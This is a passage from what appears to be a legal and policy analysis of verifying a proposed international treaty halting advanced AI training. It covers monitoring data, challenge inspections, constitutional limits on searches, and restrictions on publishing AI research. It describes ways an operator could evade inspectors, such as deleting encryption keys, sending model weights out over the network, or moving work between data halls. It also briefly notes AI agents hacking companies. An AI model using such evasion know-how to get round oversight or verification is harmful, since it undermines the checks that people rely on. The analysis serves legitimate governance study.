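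Scher and colleagues' main reply is better, but it only covers the case where somebody builds a superintelligence that obeys its builder, which they consider unlikely on the current path. They would need to show that this case is likely enough for the power it would give the owner to outweigh the risk of abuse by the regime. They would also need to show that a cap requires this much monitoring. Governments that rejected their draft would not have to race, since they could adopt the same cap with sealed checks and much less data sharing.

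Critics have to explain how a government would use the monitor's data to control people. A searchable archive of prompts would be ideal for finding dissidents, but a register of chips in data centres would not help. The objection is therefore strong for the kinds of data in the bottom rows of the table and fairly weak for those in the top rows. Critics should also consider that, without an agreement, two states racing for superintelligence might watch their AI industries at least as closely.

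The worry about permanence has many precedents. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk from 2001 to 2015. The public learned the full extent of the programme only in 2013, through a leak. In 2014 a federal oversight board could not find a case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

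Such systems also acquire new uses. The EU built its Eurodac fingerprint database to work out which country should handle an asylum claim, and gave police access to it in 2015. Records held by private companies can also be used in ways their users never intended. In 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it over copyright.

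A strict law can prevent this. Germany's truck-toll system records where lorries travel, and the toll law forbids anyone to use or seize the data under other laws. The ban survived calls in the 2000s to open the records to murder investigators. An AI monitoring law could take the same approach:

> Officials may use monitoring records only to detect and prove breaches of the training and hardware limits. No police, tax, immigration or intelligence authority may obtain or seize the records for any other purpose. The monitor must delete workload records 90 days after checking them, unless a court extends the period for a named investigation. Only a new act of parliament may extend registration to clusters below 8 H100-equivalents.

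The last sentence addresses the most likely way that monitoring companies could turn into monitoring everyone, which is that officials keep lowering the size limit as training gets cheaper. In their timetable for registering clusters, Scher and colleagues put "Never" for a single H100. A government that proposed to register one would be abandoning a limit that the regime's designers set for themselves.

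An outside auditor can watch for these changes by publishing each year how many private individuals appear in the records, how many searches used a person's name, and how often police asked for data and got it. If the number of individuals rises while the number of violations found does not, parliament should ask why.

Network taps and location keys left in place after the law expires would work just as well for other government purposes. The monitor should therefore have 90 days from expiry to remove the taps, destroy the keys and delete the registers, with the data centres' owners and the auditor present.

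## Inspecting private and military sites

Remote monitoring can show that a data centre uses more power than its declared work needs, but inspectors may have to go inside to find out why. The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. Its inspectors, like those under an AI agreement, have to look for a banned activity within a civilian industry, because factories use some of the chemicals needed for nerve gas to make ordinary products.

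Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects factories that governments have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that member's territory, including at undeclared sites.

### From request to report

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article requires a state that requests an inspection of another state to provide the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's council has 12 hours to reject the request as "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. After the inspection, the council considers whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for one and should pay some of the costs.

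The deadlines below come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* and apply to an undeclared site.

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before inspectors land | The host learns which site they want to see |
| 12 hours after they land | The host starts recording vehicles that leave |
| 24 hours after they land | The host accepts the accuser's boundary for the site or proposes a wider one |
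| 36 hours after they land | Inspectors reach the boundary |
| 108 hours after they land | Inspectors get inside |
| 84 hours after they get inside | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| 20 days after the inspection | The host sees a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The inspectors submit the final report |

The host of an undeclared site can therefore keep inspectors out for five days after the first warning. For most declared factories, the host must let inspectors in within about 27 hours of their landing.

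A five-day delay is tolerable when inspecting for chemicals, which leave traces in pipes and soil, but it is far too long for AI. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete four 10^24 FLOP training runs in that time, and its operator could make the records unreadable in seconds by deleting an encryption key.

Once inside, inspectors work under "managed access", which lets the host shield anything unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it hid is unrelated to such weapons, for example by lifting part of a cover. An AI treaty could copy most of these rules, but not the right to log off computers, because inspectors would need to check what the computers have been doing.

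Nobody knows how well challenge inspections work under pressure. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that none had ever taken place as of the dispute over the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW has held practice runs, including one in the United States in 2001. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in 2018 instead of bombing suspected chemical sites. Governments probably hold back because a request could expose their intelligence sources and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections "a critical function" of the MIRI draft, so they are relying heavily on a procedure that governments have mostly not used.

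### Fitting inspections to the US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. For a criminal search, police normally need a warrant based on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime there. An administrative warrant is easier to get because a judge can issue one without any evidence against the particular business, provided officials chose the business under reasonable, neutral rules.

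The US Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, explained how treaty inspections could respect these rules. Officials would first ask the owner for consent, which the department expected most owners to give because the chemical industry supported the treaty. If the owner of a declared plant refused, the government would seek an administrative warrant, even for a challenge inspection. At an undeclared site, the government might need a criminal warrant, and if it lacked probable cause, the inspection would not happen. The department maintained that the United States would still comply with the Convention, which requires hosts to allow as much access as their constitutional rules on searches permit.

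Congress chose stricter rules in 1998. Under *22 USC 6725*, an owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". Any challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal warrant, even at a declared plant. The judge sees the accusing state's evidence or reasons, and the warrant must list the areas, documents and computers that inspectors may examine.

The US Code also requires an FBI agent to accompany each team and excludes environmental and workplace safety officials, presumably so that an arms inspection doesn't become a search for other offences. Another section makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse entry to an authorised inspection. Since owners are free to refuse consent, this offence must apply mainly to people who defy a warrant.

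Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Senate that challenge inspections without warrants would probably fail the Supreme Court's tests. He also argued, drawing on the law professor John Yoo, that foreign inspectors could not exercise federal power because they do not answer to the American people. He thought requiring warrants would fix the constitutional problem but leave inspectors unable to catch anyone violating the treaty.

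The 1998 act largely answers the constitutional objections, since an American judge authorises the search and American officials attend it. It does much less about the problem Hersey and Ventura (1998) predicted in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, that the government would often lack the evidence for a warrant and other countries would take a refusal as a sign of guilt. They pointed out that if Iran turned inspectors away to protect a factory owner's rights, Washington would assume Iran was hiding something.

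They may overstate how often a judge would refuse a warrant, because a detailed account from an insider, backed up by power bills, could well amount to probable cause. Congress itself created a bigger gap by letting the President refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security. The Convention lets a host protect its secrets but not use them to conceal a violation, and if the host refuses an inspection outright, other members can't tell which it is doing.

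European law is more flexible about warrants. The European Court of Human Rights has treated business premises as part of the protected "home" since *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992). In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), it ruled against France because competition officials had searched companies' offices without a judge's authorisation and with few other safeguards. The Court can accept a search without a prior warrant if a judge can review it thoroughly afterwards. Britain's powers rest on the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, according to UK government guidance for companies. The act lets a minister authorise inspectors to enter.

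### How the MIRI draft compares

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Article X of their draft allows faster inspections and leaves out many of the Convention's protections.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft, Article X |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an undeclared site | Within 108 hours of landing | Within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision |
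| People leaving the site | No searches of people or private cars | Officials "from a Party" may inspect people and vehicles |
| Inspectors | No nationals of the accuser or the accused | Anyone whom both sides approve |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 per party |
| Length of visit | 84 hours | No limit |
| National constitutions | The host may take them into account | Not mentioned |

The shorter deadline makes sense for AI. The limit of 20 inspections does little to protect a small country, because Luxembourg could face as many as the United States, which has thousands of data centres. A limit that rose with a country's computing capacity would be fairer.

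If both sides must approve the inspectors, a government with something to hide could reject every name until the 24 hours ran out. The draft requires the Technical Body to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would solve the problem if parties had to raise any objections when a name was added to the list.

Searching people as they leave a site would cause the most trouble in court. Federal agents need no warrant to watch a building from a public road, and in *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986) the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to photograph a chemical plant from the air. But searching an engineer's bag would normally require a warrant or specific grounds for suspecting that engineer. The police also generally need a warrant to search a phone, under *Riley v. California* (2014). The draft doesn't say which party's officials would do the searching. Chinese officials at a site in Ohio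 would have no power to stop anybody unless Congress gave it to them, which is hard to imagine.

Searching employees' bags would not achieve much either. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. An employee could carry that out on a memory card, but the operator could also send it over a 10-gigabit-per-second network link in 80 seconds. A warrant that let agents record or briefly suspend outgoing traffic would be more effective than one for searching bags, and would intrude less on the staff.

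### One data centre, hour by hour

Suppose China has evidence that a company is hiding 2,000 H100s in an Ohio warehouse. At full speed they could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about six days, so the Convention's timetable would use up most of the time available to stop it. An American law could meet the draft's deadline like this:

| Hour | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Executive Council approves the inspection, and China gives US officials evidence they can show a judge | The treaty |
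| 1 | The FBI watches the building while prosecutors prepare a warrant application | No warrant needed |
| 4 | Agents secure the building and ask the owner for consent | Probable cause and a real risk of losing evidence |
| 5 | The owner refuses, and a magistrate hears the application by video | Fourth Amendment |
| 8 | The magistrate issues a warrant, and the company receives a copy | Criminal warrant |
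| 15 | Inspectors based in the United States arrive with an FBI escort for a safety briefing | The treaty and the warrant |
| 18 | They start counting chips and comparing logs with power use | The warrant |
| 102 | They leave | An 84-hour limit copied from the Convention |

The riskiest moment is hour 4, because the 1998 act has officials ask for the owner's consent before they go to a judge, which would give a dishonest operator time to wipe the servers. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court let police keep a man out of his home for about two hours while they got a warrant, because they had good reason to fear that he would destroy drugs. Agents could use the same argument to keep staff away from the machines. They would also have to stop anyone from deleting data remotely, and Congress should specify in the statute which measures they may take.

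Getting a warrant in three hours is realistic. Federal magistrates can already issue warrants by telephone or electronically, and Australia's chemical weapons act also allows telephone warrants (Australian Government, 1994). Prosecutors are more likely to struggle with the evidence. The draft requires only "credible information", which might be an intercepted call that Beijing would refuse to show an American court. A treaty should therefore require the accuser to supply at least a summary that a judge can use.

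If the magistrate still says no, the United States would be in breach of Article X, which makes no exception for constitutional rights. The Convention obliges a host that gives less than full access to try to settle the concern in another way. An AI treaty could do the same:

> A Party that cannot obtain a warrant within 24 hours tells the Executive Council why. Within a further 48 hours, it offers other evidence, such as power records or chip invoices. A court's refusal is not evidence of a violation.

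The last sentence deals with the assumption of guilt that worried Hersey and Ventura, at least on paper.

Regular inspections of declared data centres need a simpler procedure. The Supreme Court exempts closely regulated industries from the usual warrant rules, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* it counted only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. AI companies would probably not qualify, so inspectors would probably need an administrative warrant if an owner refused entry. Congress could allow the same kind of warrant for challenge inspections of declared sites, as the Justice Department proposed in 1996, and keep the criminal standard for undeclared ones.

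### Trade secrets

Confidentiality is a binding duty under the Convention. Its annex on confidential information has the same legal force as the main articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The 1998 act also bars inspectors from examining research, pricing, personnel and patent data unless the Convention requires access.

An AI law could copy the exclusions for prices and patents, but it could not exclude research data, because training code may be the only proof of a forbidden run. Re-running jobs in sealed clusters would help, but until such clusters are ready, inspectors will sometimes have to read a company's most valuable code. Drafters could bar those inspectors from working for a rival AI company for two years.

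AI companies have begun to let outsiders in voluntarily. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on terms that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the published post. Terms improved within months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, reports that six METR staff received access similar to an employee's, and compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in November, describes agreements covering METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

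Even a narrow power to redact can hide important evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, especially for a regime meant to slow everyone down, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of that evidence.

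Under the Convention, a host may mark passages in the draft report as confidential, but the inspectorate has the final say on removing them, which it does "wherever possible". An AI regime should give its inspectorate the same power, and its public reports should mark each cut. The reports could also follow METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, in which METR tried to flag every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the document under review.

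### Military sites

Inspectors would not need a warrant to enter the US government's own data centres, because the Fourth Amendment protects people and companies from the government. The obstacle is secrecy, and Scher and colleagues expect that some militaries and intelligence agencies will want no monitoring at all. Their draft provides for lighter checks at sensitive sites during routine monitoring, but Article X doesn't explain how a challenge inspection of such a site would work.

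Letting inspectors choose a sample of rooms is a good compromise, although it is much more likely to catch large violations than small ones. Suppose a military data centre has 20 halls and a secret training run occupies four of them. If inspectors pick five halls at random, they have a 72% chance of choosing at least one of the four. If the run fits into a single hall, the chance drops to 25%. The host would have to open the chosen halls before anyone could move the work elsewhere. It could still cover screens and labels that have nothing to do with training.

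A military host should also not be able to refuse inspection outright. Until the two sides agree on another check, a host that will not open a data hall could let inspectors seal the hall's network links or watch its chips being switched off. The chemical weapons act lets the President reject inspections, which would defeat this requirement, so Congress should leave that power out of an AI statute.

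### When inspectors spy

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq to find and destroy its chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. They destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological ones. Iraq repeatedly blocked the inspectors and accused them of spying. In June 1996 the Council demanded unrestricted access, but later that month the chief inspector agreed to send only a small team into sites that Iraq considered sensitive.

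The complaint was partly true. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and US officials acknowledged some of this. The inspectors had a legitimate reason to listen, because the security services that guarded Saddam Hussein were also hiding weapons. But the same information could help the United States find targets or overthrow the government. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never went back. A year later, the Security Council replaced their organisation with one whose inspectors were on the UN payroll instead of on loan from governments.

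The MIRI draft would invite the same suspicion. It requires inspectors to pass on only what is "pertinent" to the agreement, but it gives the United States and China unfiltered access to the Technical Body's information, including inspection results. Both countries would use that information in verification efforts that build on their intelligence services. The Indian or French government would have good reason to assume that whatever an inspector saw would reach both the United States and China.

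The host also has little power over an inspector who misbehaves. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors immunities modelled on those of diplomats, and if the host suspects abuse, the two sides hold consultations. Immunity is still worth having, since a host could otherwise arrest an inspector who found something. The better protection is to limit who inspects and what they bring back:

> No inspector may be a national of the accusing or the inspected state, or have worked for an intelligence service in the past ten years. Inspectors use only equipment that the host has examined. Governments may give intelligence to the Technical Body, but receive only its findings on compliance.

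This rule would exclude some skilled people from the inspectorate, because intelligence services employ many of the experts best at finding hidden computers. They could still supply tips.

An inspectorate also needs money that no single government can withhold. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause its work in Syria. Under the MIRI draft, either founder could halt inspections by falling behind on its share of the budget. Requiring both to deposit two years' contributions in advance would give the inspectors time to finish their work and the other parties time to find other funding.

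## Restricting research and publication

Inspectors can find a hidden training run, but they can't stop researchers from working out how to train an equally capable system with a third of the computation. The research ban in Article VIII of the MIRI draft is meant to prevent such advances. It covers research on better training methods, ways of spreading training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. The Coalition Technical Body would classify such research as either "Controlled", which scientists could continue under monitoring, or "Banned".

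The ban covers more than experiments. Governments must not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, and the draft's examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it. A national law that carried this out could make a university lecture illegal. Scher and colleagues also want each country to prevent any part of a project that takes place on its territory, for example when a company in one country hires someone in another to run chips in a third.

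Scher and colleagues want the ban because better methods would undo any limit on computing. They think much more efficient methods are possible, since people learn from far less data than AI systems do. More efficient chips would also draw less power, so a secret data centre would be harder to spot.

This is a strong argument for restricting some research, but the ban could also block work that the regime needs. In 2022, OpenAI used human feedback to train a small language model to follow instructions, and people preferred its answers to those of a model a hundred times larger. This technique made the model both easier to control and more useful. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until someone can build superintelligence safely, so banning such research could prolong the halt.

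A paper on how to fake a chip's location would likewise "undermine verification", but inspectors would badly want to read it. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing. An AI law could give inspectors the same head start and then let the researcher publish.

### Freedom of expression and of science

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart "information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". The UN Human Rights Committee counts teaching as a form of expression. A government may restrict expression only to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. That list does not include public safety, which is the natural aim for most enforcement powers. A drafter could rely instead on the rights of others,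 which include the right to life.

In General Comment 34 (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that a government restricting expression must show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". A complete recipe for training a dangerous system on 16 chips might meet that standard, but a paper that reduces the computation needed for training by 2% would not. Yet 55 such papers, if their reductions compounded, would cut the computation to a third (0.98^55 ≈ 0.33). Much of the danger Scher and colleagues describe could build up from many small improvements like these, while courts judge one publication at a time.

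Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". In General Comment 25 (2020), the UN committee that monitors the covenant explained that scientists should be able to choose their aims and methods and work with colleagues abroad. States may limit research, but they must meet a strict burden of justification when they limit its content. The committee also endorsed precaution against harm that threatens life or is serious and irreversible, so a state defending limits on AI research could cite the comment, as could the researchers challenging them.

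The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression, but not the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which protects freedom of scientific research. China has ratified only the second. Each could therefore point out that it is not bound as a treaty party to respect one of the two freedoms.

The European Court of Human Rights allows some orders that stop publication in advance, but it examines them very closely. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), it accepted that Britain could temporarily stop newspapers from printing a former spy's allegations, but ruled against Britain for keeping the ban after the spy's memoir went on sale in the United States. A European government would have the same trouble suppressing a training method that anyone could download from a website in a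 country outside the regime.

### The hydrogen bomb article

American courts are even more hostile to prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Lawyers have since treated that phrase as the test for such orders.

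Nuclear research is the closest precedent for AI. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing government documents. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Scher and colleagues cite the act as a model for their research restrictions.

The government tested the act in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. He thought the article might help another country build a bomb sooner, though it probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide. He wrote that wrongly ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation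 for us all".

About six months later, a newspaper in the same state printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article. No higher court decided whether the judge was right, or whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they arise.

A government defending an AI research ban would still cite the case, and its argument would be stronger in one respect. The judge noted that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base as well as the design. A better training method reduces the number of chips needed, so the information itself removes part of the obstacle. But the government in that case could prove what hydrogen bombs do, and nobody has built a superintelligence. The injunction also failed because other people could assemble the same facts, and many more people study AI training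 than ever studied bomb design in public.

### From encryption to printed guns

In the 1990s the United States controlled encryption software as it controlled weapons. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written and the paper describing it. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. It found that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas.

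The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules, the rehearing became moot, and the opinion never regained legal force.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials required a licence to export the electronic version of his textbook chapter containing code, but not the printed version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

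Neither of these cases produced a lasting ruling that the government couldn't restrict the code, though people often sum them up as "code is speech". A year after *Junger*, a New York appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did to a DVD, regardless of what programmers could learn from reading it.

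The current dispute is over a New Jersey law that forbids anyone to give unlicensed residents computer files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected a challenge by Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files. The court held that the First Amendment covers code only when a person uses it to communicate ideas. It said judges should consider the code's technical form, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates, if anything. The company lost because its complaint did not explain enough about its files for the court to apply this test.

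In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the Third Circuit's ruling contradicts *Junger*, under which a court first accepts that code is speech and then asks whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. Under the Third Circuit's approach, an AI researcher could lose before the government had to justify the restriction. Defense Distributed adds that a federal court in Florida adopted the new test within two weeks.

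The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey initially declined to respond and the Court then asked it to. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and the Court had not yet said whether it would take the case. If it does, its ruling could also settle how the government may treat AI code.

### Classifying research and licensing models

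Mark and Scher distinguish classifying AI research from requiring a licence to release an AI model. They consider classification a "classic" prior restraint once the government enforces it against someone who wants to publish. The government would then probably have to meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case, and Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for doing so with a speculative danger, even an existential one.

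They expect a licensing system to do better, even if a court decides that models are speech. The law would need to set clear standards, require prompt decisions, let applicants go to court, and make the government justify each refusal. A system that applies regardless of a model's content might not need all these safeguards. Under "intermediate scrutiny", a court would ask only whether the system is substantially related to an important government interest.

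Mark and Scher admit that safety tests for language models might not count as neutral, because the tests check what a model writes. A test for bioweapon instructions, for example, singles out a subject. A FLOP limit avoids this problem because it applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on chemistry. Drafters who want a rule to survive in an American court should therefore rely on computing limits where they can.

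In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive potential. The government has more evidence now, since AI agents have hacked real companies, but that evidence would support a licensing rule better than a ban on a paper. To block publication, prosecutors would have to connect that paper to a specific disaster.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the case about advice to terrorist groups, would help governments defend restrictions on research because the government in that case did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. But the Court stressed that people could still speak independently about those groups. The decision might support a ban on coaching a laboratory that the government had officially listed as dangerous, though it offers much less support for banning a public lecture.

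The draft's prohibition on "encouraging" banned research needs the most revision. Taken literally, it could cover a newspaper column arguing that the ban is a mistake. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration only by reading it to mean deliberately soliciting or helping with a specific unlawful act. An AI statute should include that limit in its text.

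Banning experiments is easier to defend than banning publication. Governments already regulate experiments on people and animals, and the US Supreme Court has never recognised a general constitutional right to carry out research. A ban would be harder to defend in Germany, where the constitution guarantees freedom of research without listing permitted limits. The government would have to show that the ban protected something else in the constitution, such as human life.

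### Are model weights speech?

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights aren't speech because people don't use them to tell each other anything. Even experts can't read them, and they serve mainly as instructions to a computer. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat sharing weights as conduct.

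Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If someone posted weights as a protest against AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win. A ban might also violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's machine code isn't speech.

By contrast, Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that limits on the size or distribution of language models must pass strict scrutiny. Developers choose the text they train a language model on, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated selecting and compiling other people's speech as expression. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis adds that a digital photograph, like a model's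 weights, is a list of numbers that nobody can understand without software.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) makes a similar argument about what chatbots write. It also relies on the public's right to receive information, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1965 for a man who wanted to read a Chinese propaganda magazine. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

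The comparison between model weights and a photograph is weaker than it looks, because software turns an image file back into the picture the photographer took, whereas weights can produce endless text that nobody chose. Paradis is much more convincing about governments that control training data to control opinions. The Chinese government audits models for political content, and an American law that did the same should face strict scrutiny. A FLOP limit, by contrast, would apply equally to a Fox News model and an MSNBC model.

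Rozenshtein goes a little too far in the other direction. Some researchers analyze weights to learn how models work, and a small model that someone posts for colleagues to study has a lot in common with Bernstein's program. Mark and Scher also think weights probably fall outside the First Amendment, partly because they believe the Ninth Circuit refused to protect machine-readable code in Bernstein's case, but the Third Circuit points out that the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on that question.

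Suppose a researcher discovers how to train AI with a third of the computation and wants to post a ten-page paper, 400 lines of source code, and the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model (about 14 gigabytes). The table shows how each approach would apply to these three items.

| Approach | Paper | Source code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozenshtein | Speech | Speech if people use it to share ideas | Generally not speech |
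| Paradis | Intermediate scrutiny if it contains only instructions | Usually intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Mark and Scher | Speech, so blocking it is a classic prior restraint | Probably speech | Probably not speech |
| Third Circuit | Ordinary speech, so the test for code does not apply | Covered if posted to explain the method | Covered only if the release communicates an idea |

Paradis's approach has the odd result that the government could block publication of a training method more easily than publication of the model trained with it. The other approaches give the most protection to the paper, which is also the item that most undermines a limit on computing, because it lets everyone with 16 chips train better models from then on. Releasing the weights adds only one model of fixed ability.

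### Milder ways to slow research

The easiest way for a government to restrict dangerous research is to refuse to fund it. In 2014 the United States paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and lifted the pause three years later. American law lets the government decide what to fund, but not use its grants to control what recipients say outside the funded project. The conditions on an AI grant should therefore apply only to the work it funds.

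Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Funding conditions would have a big effect on universities but very little on the companies that lead AI development, which pay for their own research. To cover these companies, the draft would ban private funding too, but a ban on spending one's own money is much harsher than the loss of a grant.

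Scientists can also agree among themselves to stop research. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions. They ruled out the riskiest experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The US government turned the results into guidelines for the laboratories it funded, so compliance was soon no longer voluntary for them.

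Physicists had tried secrecy before the Second World War. Mark and Scher recount that Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers, including a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding the graphite result may have made a real difference. But in 1939 Szilard had failed to persuade a rival group in Paris to keep its work on nuclear chain reactions secret.

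A voluntary halt restricts nobody's rights unless officials threaten people who refuse to join, but those who refuse can carry on. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and the leading companies kept going. The biologists at Asilomar gave up some experiments for a while, whereas an AI company that stops alone could lose its business. Companies that stop together may need an exemption from competition law, which Congress could grant.

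Reviewing papers before publication would allow a government to stop a few without banning a whole field. The United States already does something like this with inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order people who apply for a patent not to publish, disclose or even use their invention. An order normally lasts a year unless officials renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. An AI law should copy both features and add a deadline and a judge:

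An author whose paper may fall within a published category of banned research sends it to the national research agency. Within 21 days, the agency clears the paper or asks a court to delay it. If the agency does neither, the author may publish. The court rules within another 30 days. The agency must prove that the paper would help someone evade the agreement's limits in a way that existing publications do not. A delay lasts at most one year unless the court renews it. The author may always disclose that the agency objected.

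Even with these safeguards, courts in the United States might strike down a compulsory review. The safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors looking for obscenity, which the state could lawfully ban. Following them doesn't give the government a right to ban a scientific paper. American officials might do better with voluntary review, which cryptographers tried in the 1980s by sending papers to the National Security Agency for comment.

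The Netherlands went further in 2012, when it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing research on bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The government granted the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement the next year, but an appeals court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds.

Review also depends on reviewers recognising which papers are important. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages. A reviewer might well have cleared it as research on a specific application, which the MIRI draft would allow and even encourage. Review would also miss methods that people publish in non-party states or explain to colleagues in conversation.

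The remaining option is to control only the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced that companies would need a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted weights that developers had already published, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May. A stricter law could require a licence before anyone published the weights of a large new model, because nobody can recall a file after thousands of people have downloaded it.

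Companies would resist such restrictions. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* describes a letter in which 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google later added their names. The companies have money at stake, but so do many small firms and universities that depend on downloading large models because they can't afford to train them.

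Controlling weights would interfere least with scientific debate, since researchers could still publish papers and most code. But they could also publish the better training methods that Article VIII is meant to stop, so the regime would have to lower its limits on chips more quickly.

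## Questioning and tracking researchers, and protecting informants

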